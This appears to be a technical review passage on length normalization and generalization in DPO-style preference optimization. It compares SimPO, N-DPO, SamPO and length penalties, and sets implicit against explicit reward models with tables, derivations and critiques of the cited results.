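Removing normalization cut SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% in the Mistral-Base setting, below DPO's 15.1%. Removing the target margin instead cut it to 16.8%. With the instruction-tuned Mistral, removing normalization lowered the win rate from 32.1% to 19.1%.

Longer answers do not fully explain the drop in score. In the instruction-tuned setting, the model without normalization wrote answers to AlpacaEval 2 that were 6% shorter than SimPO's, yet it scored 13 points lower. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the outputs of models trained without normalization. Repetition would be an easy way to satisfy the summed objective, because repeated text is predictable and so has a high log-probability per token.

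The scale of the reward may be a confound. Without dividing by length, a 100-nat gap at $\beta = 2.0$ becomes a reward difference of 200, so the loss is extreme on almost every pair unless $\beta$ is lowered as well. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which was also compared, provides a partial check. It also trains on the summed log-probability, but with a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1 and an added term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Its length-controlled win rates were 9.8% in Mistral-Base and 23.8% with the instruction-tuned model, where its answers were 48% longer than SimPO's. A summed reward therefore did much worse than SimPO even at a suitable scale.

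Normalization seems to matter less in some other objectives. RRHF and SLiC-HF are older ranking methods that both include an imitation term, but RRHF ranks responses by average log-probability and SLiC-HF by the sum. RRHF's length-controlled win rate was 11.6% with Mistral-Base, compared with 10.9% for SLiC-HF. With the instruction-tuned model, the rates were 25.3% and 24.1%. These differences are about the size of the sampling error. The two methods also have different target margins, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

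### Length-normalized DPO

Unlike SimPO, length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model. It replaces DPO's summed log-ratio with the mean. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* credits the method to Ahrabian and colleagues (2025) and describes it as making responses more concise and training more stable. The divisor should count exactly the tokens whose log-ratios are in the sum, including any end-of-turn token, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* specifies.

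Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, start from length-normalized DPO and add a penalty:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x) = \pi(y\mid x)^{1/\lvert y\rvert}.$$

The penalty discourages lowering the probabilities of both responses at once, which DPO often does. The paper calls the result N-DPO, and N-SimPO is SimPO with the same penalty. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback with each method, then measured accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (UF), Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and HelpSteer2 (HS). The table gives the accuracies, in percent, for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 7B.

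| Training method | Llama, UF | Llama, HH | Llama, HS | OLMo, UF | OLMo, HH | OLMo, HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.7 | 59.6 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 53.3 | 64.1 |
| N-DPO | 77.2 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 54.6 | 64.3 |
| SimPO | 76.2 | 57.0 | 67.2 | 60.2 | 55.5 | 53.7 |
| N-SimPO | 75.8 | 57.6 | 68.0 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 56.8 |

N-DPO beats DPO in five of the six columns. But the paper scores every model with a length-normalized reward, including the one trained with ordinary DPO, so the DPO row isn't the accuracy of the summed log-ratio, the reward that DPO trains. Scoring the DPO model with that reward could change the ranking of any pair whose responses differ in length.

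The gains on UltraFeedback are also about the same size as inconsistencies in the paper. In the main results, N-DPO leads DPO by 2.5 points for Llama and 2.1 for OLMo. A separate table, which varies $\lambda$, lists N-DPO's accuracy at the same $\lambda$ as 79.1% for Llama and 75.9% for OLMo, which is 1.9 and 2.6 points higher than in the main results.

The largest gain, on HelpSteer2, appears to come from a small test set. Nearly all the HelpSteer2 percentages in the paper are multiples of 1/384, which suggests that the test set has 384 pairs. If so, N-DPO ranked 26 more pairs correctly than DPO for Llama and one more for OLMo.

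The exception is N-DPO's result for the third model, Mistral 7B Instruct, where the row seems to contain a misprint. It lists accuracies of 94.28%, 81.94% and 56.33%, but 94.28% is the model's win rate on the original AlpacaEval elsewhere in the paper. If the other two numbers belong one column to the left, N-DPO scores 81.9% on UltraFeedback and 56.3% on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, each 1.2 points above DPO.

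These results only partly support Meng and colleagues' finding that SimPO has higher reward accuracy than DPO. On UltraFeedback, SimPO's accuracy is 1.4 points higher than DPO's for Mistral and 1.5 points higher for Llama, but 10.9 points lower for OLMo. Im and colleagues had difficulty applying SimPO to OLMo, where the smallest learning rate, margin and $\beta$ they tried gave the best answers. SimPO may therefore have lower accuracy there because it suits that model poorly.

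For length normalization without the penalty, the paper reports only win rates. On the original AlpacaEval, which has no length control, normalized DPO scored slightly below ordinary DPO for all three models:

| Model | Ordinary DPO | Length-normalized DPO | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 94.7% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 91.7% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 79.6% | 78.4% | 81.2% |

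Such small differences could be noise, or they could arise because normalization made the answers shorter and the judge preferred longer ones. The win rates are also weaker evidence because Im and colleagues used them to choose their training settings. They don't report a correlation with length, so their experiments can't show whether normalization made the reward depend less on length.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* reports that adding length normalization to a version of DPO that weights tokens by attention significantly lowered scores on the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard benchmarks. The paper notes that normalization also effectively reduces $\beta$. Arena-Hard has no length penalty, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it favours longer answers, so a lower score there doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

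### When dividing by length corrects too much

Dividing by length works best when training changes all tokens by similar amounts, but Im and colleagues found that a few tokens account for most of the change. In the DPO-trained Mistral, the log-probability of 4.9% of tokens fell by more than 2 nats. Multiplying the number of these tokens by their average fall gives about 68% of the net drop in log-probability. In OLMo, 1.8% of tokens account for the same share.

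Suppose one token's log-ratio falls by 10 nats and nothing else changes. The mean log-ratio falls by 0.1 in a 100-token response and by 0.025 in a 400-token response. If every response had one such token, the normalized reward would be higher for longer responses, while the summed log-ratio would be the same at every length. If the number of these tokens grew in proportion to length, normalization would be the right correction. Both probably happen, since OLMo's outliers include line breaks, which are more numerous in longer texts, and the end-of-text marker, which occurs once per response.

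### Long reasoning traces

The case for normalization is stronger for reasoning models, whose responses can run to tens of thousands of tokens. *LaSeR* (2025) tracked the summed log-ratio of each of 32 solutions to one competition mathematics problem, all written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. The sum grew with token count in all 32, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher sums. Since incorrect solutions are generally longer than correct ones, the paper concludes that this reward is unreliable for choosing between them. Some growth is expected even without a learned preference for length, because a model's own text has a positive log-ratio on average.

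*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo et al., 2026) used length-normalized DPO to train Violetto, a one-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training ran for 140 updates of 128 pairs each, with $\beta = 5$ and responses of up to 65,536 tokens. For a 10,000-token response, dividing $\beta$ by the length gives a multiplier of 0.0005 on the summed log-ratio. DPO on much shorter responses usually uses 0.1.

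Prignano and colleagues write that dividing by length removes the bias, but they support this with an argument about the formula, not a measurement. Normalization cannot stop the model from learning a length preference present in the labels.

Violetto's preference pairs could contain a length bias, because a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. Any consistent difference in length between the two models' responses would also separate chosen from rejected. The finished model's mathematics scores cannot show whether DPO picked up such a bias, because Violetto went through three rounds of reinforcement learning afterward. A direct test would be to measure how often the normalized reward scores the longer response higher on held-out pairs, straight after the DPO stage, and compare that rate with the share of pairs whose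 chosen response is longer.

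## How well does ranking accuracy hold up on unfamiliar data?

Held-out pairs usually come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the two sets share topics, annotators and the models that wrote the responses. When developers use an implicit reward to label new responses, those responses may share none of these with the training data.

Accuracy on a new dataset can be low because the reward generalizes badly or because the new labels are noisier. To distinguish these causes, researchers train an explicit reward model on the same preference pairs and test both. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) made an early comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, with the training pairs in the same order for both models. The implicit reward had lower validation accuracy at three model sizes and with four random seeds. But the validation pairs were also Reddit summaries, so the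 experiment did not test unfamiliar data.

### Testing on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward from three instruction-tuned models, each time on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, the Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), or Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five unfamiliar datasets: the other two training datasets, WebGPT, Nectar (chat responses ranked by GPT-4), and a set of summaries. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the five unfamiliar datasets averaged.

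| Base model | Training data | Familiar, implicit | Familiar, explicit | Unfamiliar, implicit | Unfamiliar, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
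| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

Across the nine rows, implicit and explicit rewards are equally accurate on familiar pairs, at about 77%. On unfamiliar pairs, the implicit rewards average 63.5% and the explicit ones 66.3%. Lin and colleagues report a mean loss of 3% and a maximum of 7% for the implicit reward over five out-of-distribution settings, measured against the explicit reward's accuracy. The drop from familiar to unfamiliar data is much larger, about 13 points for the implicit rewards and 10 for the explicit ones.

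The model with higher held-out accuracy can also be the less accurate one on unfamiliar data. In three of the nine rows, the implicit reward was 2 to 4 points more accurate on familiar pairs but 1 to 2 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

The explicit reward won 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and over 90% on unfamiliar data. The second figure is probably based on averages over the five datasets, because the lead is less consistent on individual ones. For Gemma 2B, the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, though never by much more than a point. It also averaged higher on RewardBench after training on Arena (60.1% against 56.3%), but trailed there by 6 to 7 points after training on the other two datasets.

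A new dataset usually changes both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately with Gemma 2B. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles that the same annotators had labelled. They changed the responses by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts and having two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests. Park and colleagues found that new responses can also change how closely a reward correlates with length.

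The difference mattered when Lin and colleagues used the rewards to label new training data. They sampled eight responses to each new prompt from a DPO-trained Gemma 2B and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair. Two rounds of this raised the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

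### Why would the implicit reward generalize worse?

Razin and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, looked for a cause. Both kinds of reward can share a starting model, training pairs and loss, so they differ only in how one reads out the score. The explicit reward model's extra linear layer multiplies the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, a list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the whole response, by a trained set of weights $u$:

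$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle.$$

The implicit reward uses the probabilities of the individual tokens instead.

In a Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues, a model trained as an implicit reward learned to recognize valid cycles but not to generate them. The explicit reward was slightly less accurate on the same pairs, at 98.0%, so the implicit reward was at no disadvantage on a task where generating is much harder than checking. Partly because of this result, Razin and colleagues reject a common explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward must learn to generate good answers as well as judge them. But the difficulty of generating could still slow learning on ordinary text.

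They argue instead that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular words in the training responses. To show why, they calculate how one training step changes the reward of a response outside the training set. They keep the hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer. For a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$, a step on the pair $(x,y_w,y_l)$ changes the explicit reward by

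$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta g\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The new response's reward rises if its representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Representations tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain as well.

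For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response $v$. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient:

$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l}) - \pi_\theta(v_l\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \langle \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v_{<l})\rangle.$$

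The sum adds the terms for the chosen response and subtracts those for the rejected one. If the two tokens are the same, the coefficient is positive, and similarity to the chosen response raises the new response's reward. If they differ, the coefficient can be negative, especially when each token would have been likely in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so training a model to output "yes" can lower the reward of "certainly".

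Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.3 when it would agree, and gives "no" 0.5 and "nope" 0.3 when it would disagree. Training raises "yes" to 0.8 and lowers the other words in proportion, so "certainly" falls to 0.12, a log-ratio of −0.92. Training also lowers "no" to 0.2, and "nope" rises to 0.48, a log-ratio of +0.47. The reward is now higher for "nope" than for "certainly", although training favoured agreement.

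Razin and colleagues also prove that when responses are one token long and representations are fixed, an implicit reward model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of tokens absent from the training responses, however long training lasts. The last layer has separate weights for each token, and training never changes the weights of the absent tokens, so any two of them stay tied as answers to any prompt. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if their representations separate good answers from bad ones.

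### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

In a small experiment similar to the invented example, Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements. The chosen responses agreed, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". Four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained on 80 prompts for 50 epochs. Implicit and explicit rewards then both ranked all of the original responses correctly, even for new prompts. When the responses were changed to "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", explicit rewards still scored 100%, but implicit rewards scored only 2%, which means they almost always preferred the wrong response. This is an extreme case, because the models saw only four wordings on each side and trained on them many times.

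For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses with as little word overlap as possible and translate them into French and Spanish. They call these changes token-level shifts and expected them to hurt implicit rewards most. They also tested on mathematics and code, which they call domain shifts. In a second run, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, so other mathematics pairs became the token-level shift. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

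| Training data | Test pairs | Shift | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Token-level | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | Token-level | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | Token-level | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
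| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | None | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | Token-level | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | Domain | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The explicit reward is ahead in every token-level test, but the results after training on UltraFeedback support the theory less than that lead suggests. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of each kind of reward by about 6.5 points, so the gap between them barely changed. Translation replaces nearly all the words, yet it narrowed the gap from 10.6 points to 2.9 in French and 5.0 in Spanish. If reliance on particular words were the main cause of the gap, translation should have widened it.

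Razin and colleagues in effect reply that even familiar test pairs involve a mild token-level shift, because they express similar ideas in new words. That could explain why the implicit reward is less accurate on familiar pairs, but not why the gap narrows under translation. The gap may narrow partly because accuracies fall towards 50% as the task gets harder. Each test set also has only 200 pairs, so the French gap could be noise.

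The mathematics results are stronger evidence. After training on RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit rewards both scored 97% on held-out pairs from that dataset, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit one was near chance. When trained on general chat instead, the implicit reward scored 22 points higher on those RewardBench pairs. Training on mathematics therefore seems to have taught it something specific to RewardMATH's solutions.

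The explicit reward's 98.8% accuracy is also suspicious, because small models are unlikely to have learned to check mathematics almost perfectly from 1,000 examples. They may have learned a difference in style between correct and incorrect solutions that appears in both datasets. If so, the explicit reward generalized better across the two datasets without measuring correctness.

The implicit reward's lead on code in both runs is still unexplained. Razin and colleagues leave open when and why implicit rewards generalize better.

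### The rival explanation

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, defends a version of the explanation that Razin and colleagues reject. It argues that generating good answers is usually harder than telling good from bad, and that DPO's objective needs a larger model to fit well. It also argues that adjusting token probabilities is inefficient for learning when the vocabulary is large and many tokens are rare. To fix this, it proposes a reward without the softmax, the step that turns the network's raw token scores into probabilities.

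Existing results give some support to each side. Razin and colleagues checked that both kinds of reward fitted the training pairs with over 99% accuracy, so a failure to fit cannot explain the gaps in their tests. Difficulty in learning also would not explain why the implicit reward does better on code. However, the workshop paper's account suggests that the gap should shrink in larger models, and Lin and colleagues found that the average gap on unfamiliar data fell from 3.7 points for Gemma 2B to 1.4 for Gemma 7B. The gap was 3.2 points for Mistral 7B, so size is not the only factor.

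Testing the softmax fix on paraphrases would help distinguish the two explanations. Three of the four terms in $\rho_{k,l}$ come from the softmax. Without them, only the term for matching tokens remains. A paraphrase that shares no tokens with the training responses would then keep its original score if the representations were fixed. If Razin and colleagues are right, removing the softmax should raise accuracy in the agreement experiment from 2% to about 50%. If the softmax is the main problem, accuracy should approach the explicit reward's 100%. The prediction is only approximate because ordinary training also changes the representations.

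Another test would be to add several paraphrases of each response to the training data. This should narrow the gap if the problem is reliance on particular words, but not if the model lacks the capacity to fit DPO's objective. The UltraFeedback results on familiar data are weak evidence for the first explanation, since a larger dataset contains more ways of saying the same thing. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs and found a gap of 2.7 points for Gemma 2B, while Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs and found an average gap of 10.6 points. However, the two studies also used different models and training settings.

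### Can the reward adapt to what the prompt asks for?

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests a different kind of generalization. Its benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as formality, technicality and conciseness. Each response comes with a prompt that it suits better than the other three do. In a set about armed robbery, a terse legal definition suits someone drafting court documents, and a long, chatty explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

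This design controls for length, though Zhou and Li don't present it that way. Every response is the right choice for its own prompts and a wrong choice for the others. A reward that always favors the longer response therefore ranks exactly 50% of pairs correctly and scores the best of four responses highest 25% of the time. The table gives results for six of the 24 configurations Zhou and Li tested.

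| Model | Type of reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Discounted log-probability | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

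The two Tülu models share a base model, and the one with an explicit reward is more accurate by 7.3 points on pairs and 8.2 points on picking the best of four. Its lead on pairs ranges from 5 points on reasoning to 9 on safety. An explicit reward does not guarantee accuracy, however, since RM-Mistral-7B has one and performs at chance.

The Tülu comparison may be unfair to the implicit reward. The Tülu 3 developers trained the model with length-normalized DPO, but Zhou and Li score it with the summed log-ratio. The benchmark's most concise responses average 528 tokens and its most verbose average 1,117, so dividing by length could change many rankings.

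The score in the Qwen row uses no reference model. It is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, with each token counting 7% less than the one before, so about half of the weight falls on the first ten. This score beats both implicit rewards, possibly because an ordinary language model already gives a higher probability to a response that suits the prompt. DPO's reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes much of that information and leaves only what preference training changed. The base models differ, so testing this idea would require scoring the Tülu model both ways.

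### Which test sets expose these failures?

A reward model's accuracy on familiar pairs may come from wording, style or length that correlates with the preferred response in one dataset. The most direct check for reliance on wording is to paraphrase the held-out pairs and compare accuracy before and after. Both responses in a pair need paraphrasing, since otherwise the paraphraser's style would distinguish one from the other. Razin and colleagues checked that their paraphrases kept the original meaning and found only 9 of 400 potentially invalid. Human annotators should also relabel a sample of the paraphrased pairs, because a paraphrase can keep the meaning but lose the clarity or tone that made a response better.

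If a reward will label new data, the test pairs should use the prompts intended for that data and responses from the model that will generate it. Benchmarks that mix several subjects need a separate score for each, because an average can hide a failure in one. Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma 2B implicit reward on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. It scored 65.6% on RewardBench's easier chat pairs, compared with 89.3% for the explicit reward, but was 7 points ahead on the harder chat pairs.

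## Does the reward follow length more closely on text the model writes itself?

Changing the test data can change both the ranking accuracy and the correlation between length and reward. Researchers usually measure a DPO model's reward on responses from a preference dataset, but every DPO model, once trained, writes its own responses, called policy samples. Park and colleagues found a much stronger relation between reward and length on policy samples than on the dataset responses.

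They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and on the Reddit summaries (TL;DR), with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. They then sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 256 evaluation prompts. The chosen responses average about 80 tokens in HH and 38 in TL;DR. Their lengths vary much more in HH, with a standard deviation of 74.0 tokens compared with 13.9 in TL;DR.

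The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average, and smaller values of $\beta$, which let the policy move further from the reference model, gave longer answers. Answers grew early in training, and in one HH run they were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch. But DPO doesn't always lengthen answers this much. When Park and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-2 on UltraFeedback, its answers grew by only 9%.

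### One reward, two kinds of text

Park and colleagues fitted a linear regression of implicit reward on length for the models trained with $\beta = 0.1$. They found little or no correlation among dataset responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward among policy samples, a Pearson correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68. The other values of $\beta$ gave a similar pattern.

Park and colleagues call this out-of-distribution exploitation. Reinforcement learning repeatedly uses an explicit reward model to score new text from the policy, so the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. DPO trains only on a fixed dataset, so they were surprised to see the same problem. They attribute it to the reward being learned from a limited range of lengths and extrapolating badly when the policy's responses fall outside that range.

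A wider range of lengths can raise the correlation even if the reward function doesn't change. Suppose the reward rises by 0.01 per token, and everything else about a response adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. If lengths have a standard deviation of 14 tokens, as in TL;DR, length explains 7% of the variance in reward. If they have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, length explains 50%.

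This explanation fits TL;DR better than HH. A summary twice the average length is 2.7 standard deviations above the TL;DR mean, but a dialogue answer twice the average length is only 1.1 above the HH mean, so the HH dataset contains many answers that long. If length explained 4% of the variance in reward among HH dataset responses, the standard deviation of length would have to grow from 74 tokens to about 270 for spread alone to raise that to 36%. Answers capped at 512 tokens can't have a standard deviation above 256, so something else about the reward would have to differ between dataset responses and text the model writes itself.

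One possible explanation is that a model's own text tends to have a positive log-ratio, which accumulates over tokens. Suppose the reference model gives two words equal probability at every position, and training changes their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 without affecting when the model stops. Training has then introduced no bias towards longer or shorter text. Each favoured word adds 0.18 nats to the log-ratio and each disfavoured word subtracts 0.22, so the average log-ratio depends on the source of the text.

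| Source of the text | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (60% favoured words) | +2.0 | +8.1 |
| Reference model (50%) | −2.0 | −8.2 |
| Another writer (55%) | About 0 | About 0 |

If half of the policy's answers had 100 tokens and half had 400, length would explain 48% of the variance in reward, slightly more than Park and colleagues found. On the third writer's text, it would explain almost none. A large $R^2$ on policy samples therefore doesn't prove that DPO taught the model to reward longer answers.

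The doubling in answer length is better evidence of that, because the policy in this example would write answers no longer than its reference model's. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment that applied beam search to a fixed DPO model, which amounts to searching for responses with a high implicit reward. On TL;DR, response length rose sharply when the search used more than five beams.

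Each policy sample in the regression also appears to answer a different prompt, so the 30% to 46% figure pools across prompts and may partly reflect prompts that call for longer answers. The 32 solutions in *LaSeR* avoid this problem because they all answer one prompt, but the model wrote them too, so they can't rule out accumulation.

### A length penalty inside DPO

To shorten the answers, Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the policy should maximize:

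$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha\lvert y\rvert\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The derivation of DPO goes through as before, with $r-\alpha\lvert y\rvert$ in place of $r$. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha\lvert y\rvert)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\lvert y\rvert+\beta\log Z(x).$$

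The last term cancels within a pair, as in ordinary DPO, but the length term doesn't. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha\big(\lvert y_w\rvert-\lvert y_l\rvert\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The plus sign makes the length term a penalty because it lowers the loss when the chosen response is longer, so training raises that response's probability less strongly. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the pair's gradient weight at the start of training is 0.38 instead of 0.50 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

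A small $\alpha$ can have a large effect because the optimal policy divides it by $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each extra token lowers an answer's relative log-probability by 0.1 nats. If one answer is 100 tokens longer than another, the penalty divides the ratio of its probability to the shorter answer's by about 22,000.

The penalty kept outputs only slightly longer than those of the model before DPO, but it did much less to weaken the correlation between length and reward. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined the published plots for the 12 penalized settings (two datasets, three values of $\beta$ and two penalty strengths). In 11 of them, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in reward on policy samples.

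The 30–46% range already includes the penalized models with $\beta = 0.1$, so the fall to 19–37% is not a before-and-after measure of the penalty's effect.

Lamparth and colleagues present the remaining correlation as part of a structural weakness in DPO-like objectives. It could also arise because a penalized policy still differs from its reference model in word choice, and those differences add up over a longer answer. Separating these explanations would require varying the length while holding the content fixed.

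A strong length penalty made the correlation negative on dataset responses. This is expected, because the log-ratio of a penalized model represents $r-\alpha\lvert y\rvert$ rather than $r$. Someone who tested such a model only on the dataset would conclude that its reward favours short answers and miss the length dependence on the model's own text.

The shorter answers may also have been worse. On TL;DR with $\beta = 0.05$, the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries fell from about 56% to 45% with the weaker penalty and 44% with the stronger one. Park and colleagues describe the decline as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant in this setting. With 256 comparisons per model, a difference of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports Lamparth and colleagues' estimate. However, each setting had only one training run,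 so the decline could partly reflect variation between runs.

The penalty strengths for TL;DR are also unclear, since the paper gives them as 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and 0.02 and 0.05 in another. The smaller values match the rest of the paper. Even so, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 with a $\beta$ of 0.05 gives a severe penalty of one nat per token.

### Does the sum itself create a length bias?

Accumulation could affect training as well as measurement. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO's formula makes it depend on length, in addition to any bias in the labels. A longer response has more terms in its log-ratio, so the reward margin comes out too large when the chosen response is longer and too small when it is shorter.

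The SamPO method equalizes the number of terms by randomly sampling as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has, then summing only the sampled tokens' log-ratios. The next table shows expected margins for $\beta = 0.1$. In the "rising" columns, training has raised the log-probability of each token in the chosen response by 0.05 nats and each token in the rejected response by 0.02. In the "falling" columns, it has lowered them by 0.02 and 0.05 nats, respectively. In both cases, the chosen response's log-ratio is 0.03 nats per token higher than the rejected response's.

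| Chosen / rejected tokens | DPO, rising | DPO, falling | SamPO, rising | SamPO, falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 100 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 200 / 200 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 / 300 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rising case matches Lu and colleagues' argument. DPO's margin is largest when the chosen response is longer, and DPO ranks the pair wrongly when the chosen response is shorter. The falling case reverses this bias, and it occurs often because DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses. SamPO gives the same margins in both cases. It doesn't remove the effect of length entirely, since a pair of two long responses still gets a larger margin than a pair with one short response.

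Lu and colleagues also write that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, which is only partly right. A longer response gives training more tokens to adjust, but the weight on the pair shrinks as the margin grows. In the rising case, the weight is 0.21 when the chosen response is longer and 0.52 when it is shorter.

Their main experiment used two subsets of UltraFeedback of 27,000 pairs each. The chosen response was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 on each subset and on the full dataset, then averaged its scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, physical common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. Before preference training, the model averaged 49.7.

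| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO on the "shorter" subset left the model's average score 9 points lower than with no preference training. More than half of that loss came from the instruction-following benchmark, where the score fell from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO prevented the collapse, but its average only matched the starting model's.

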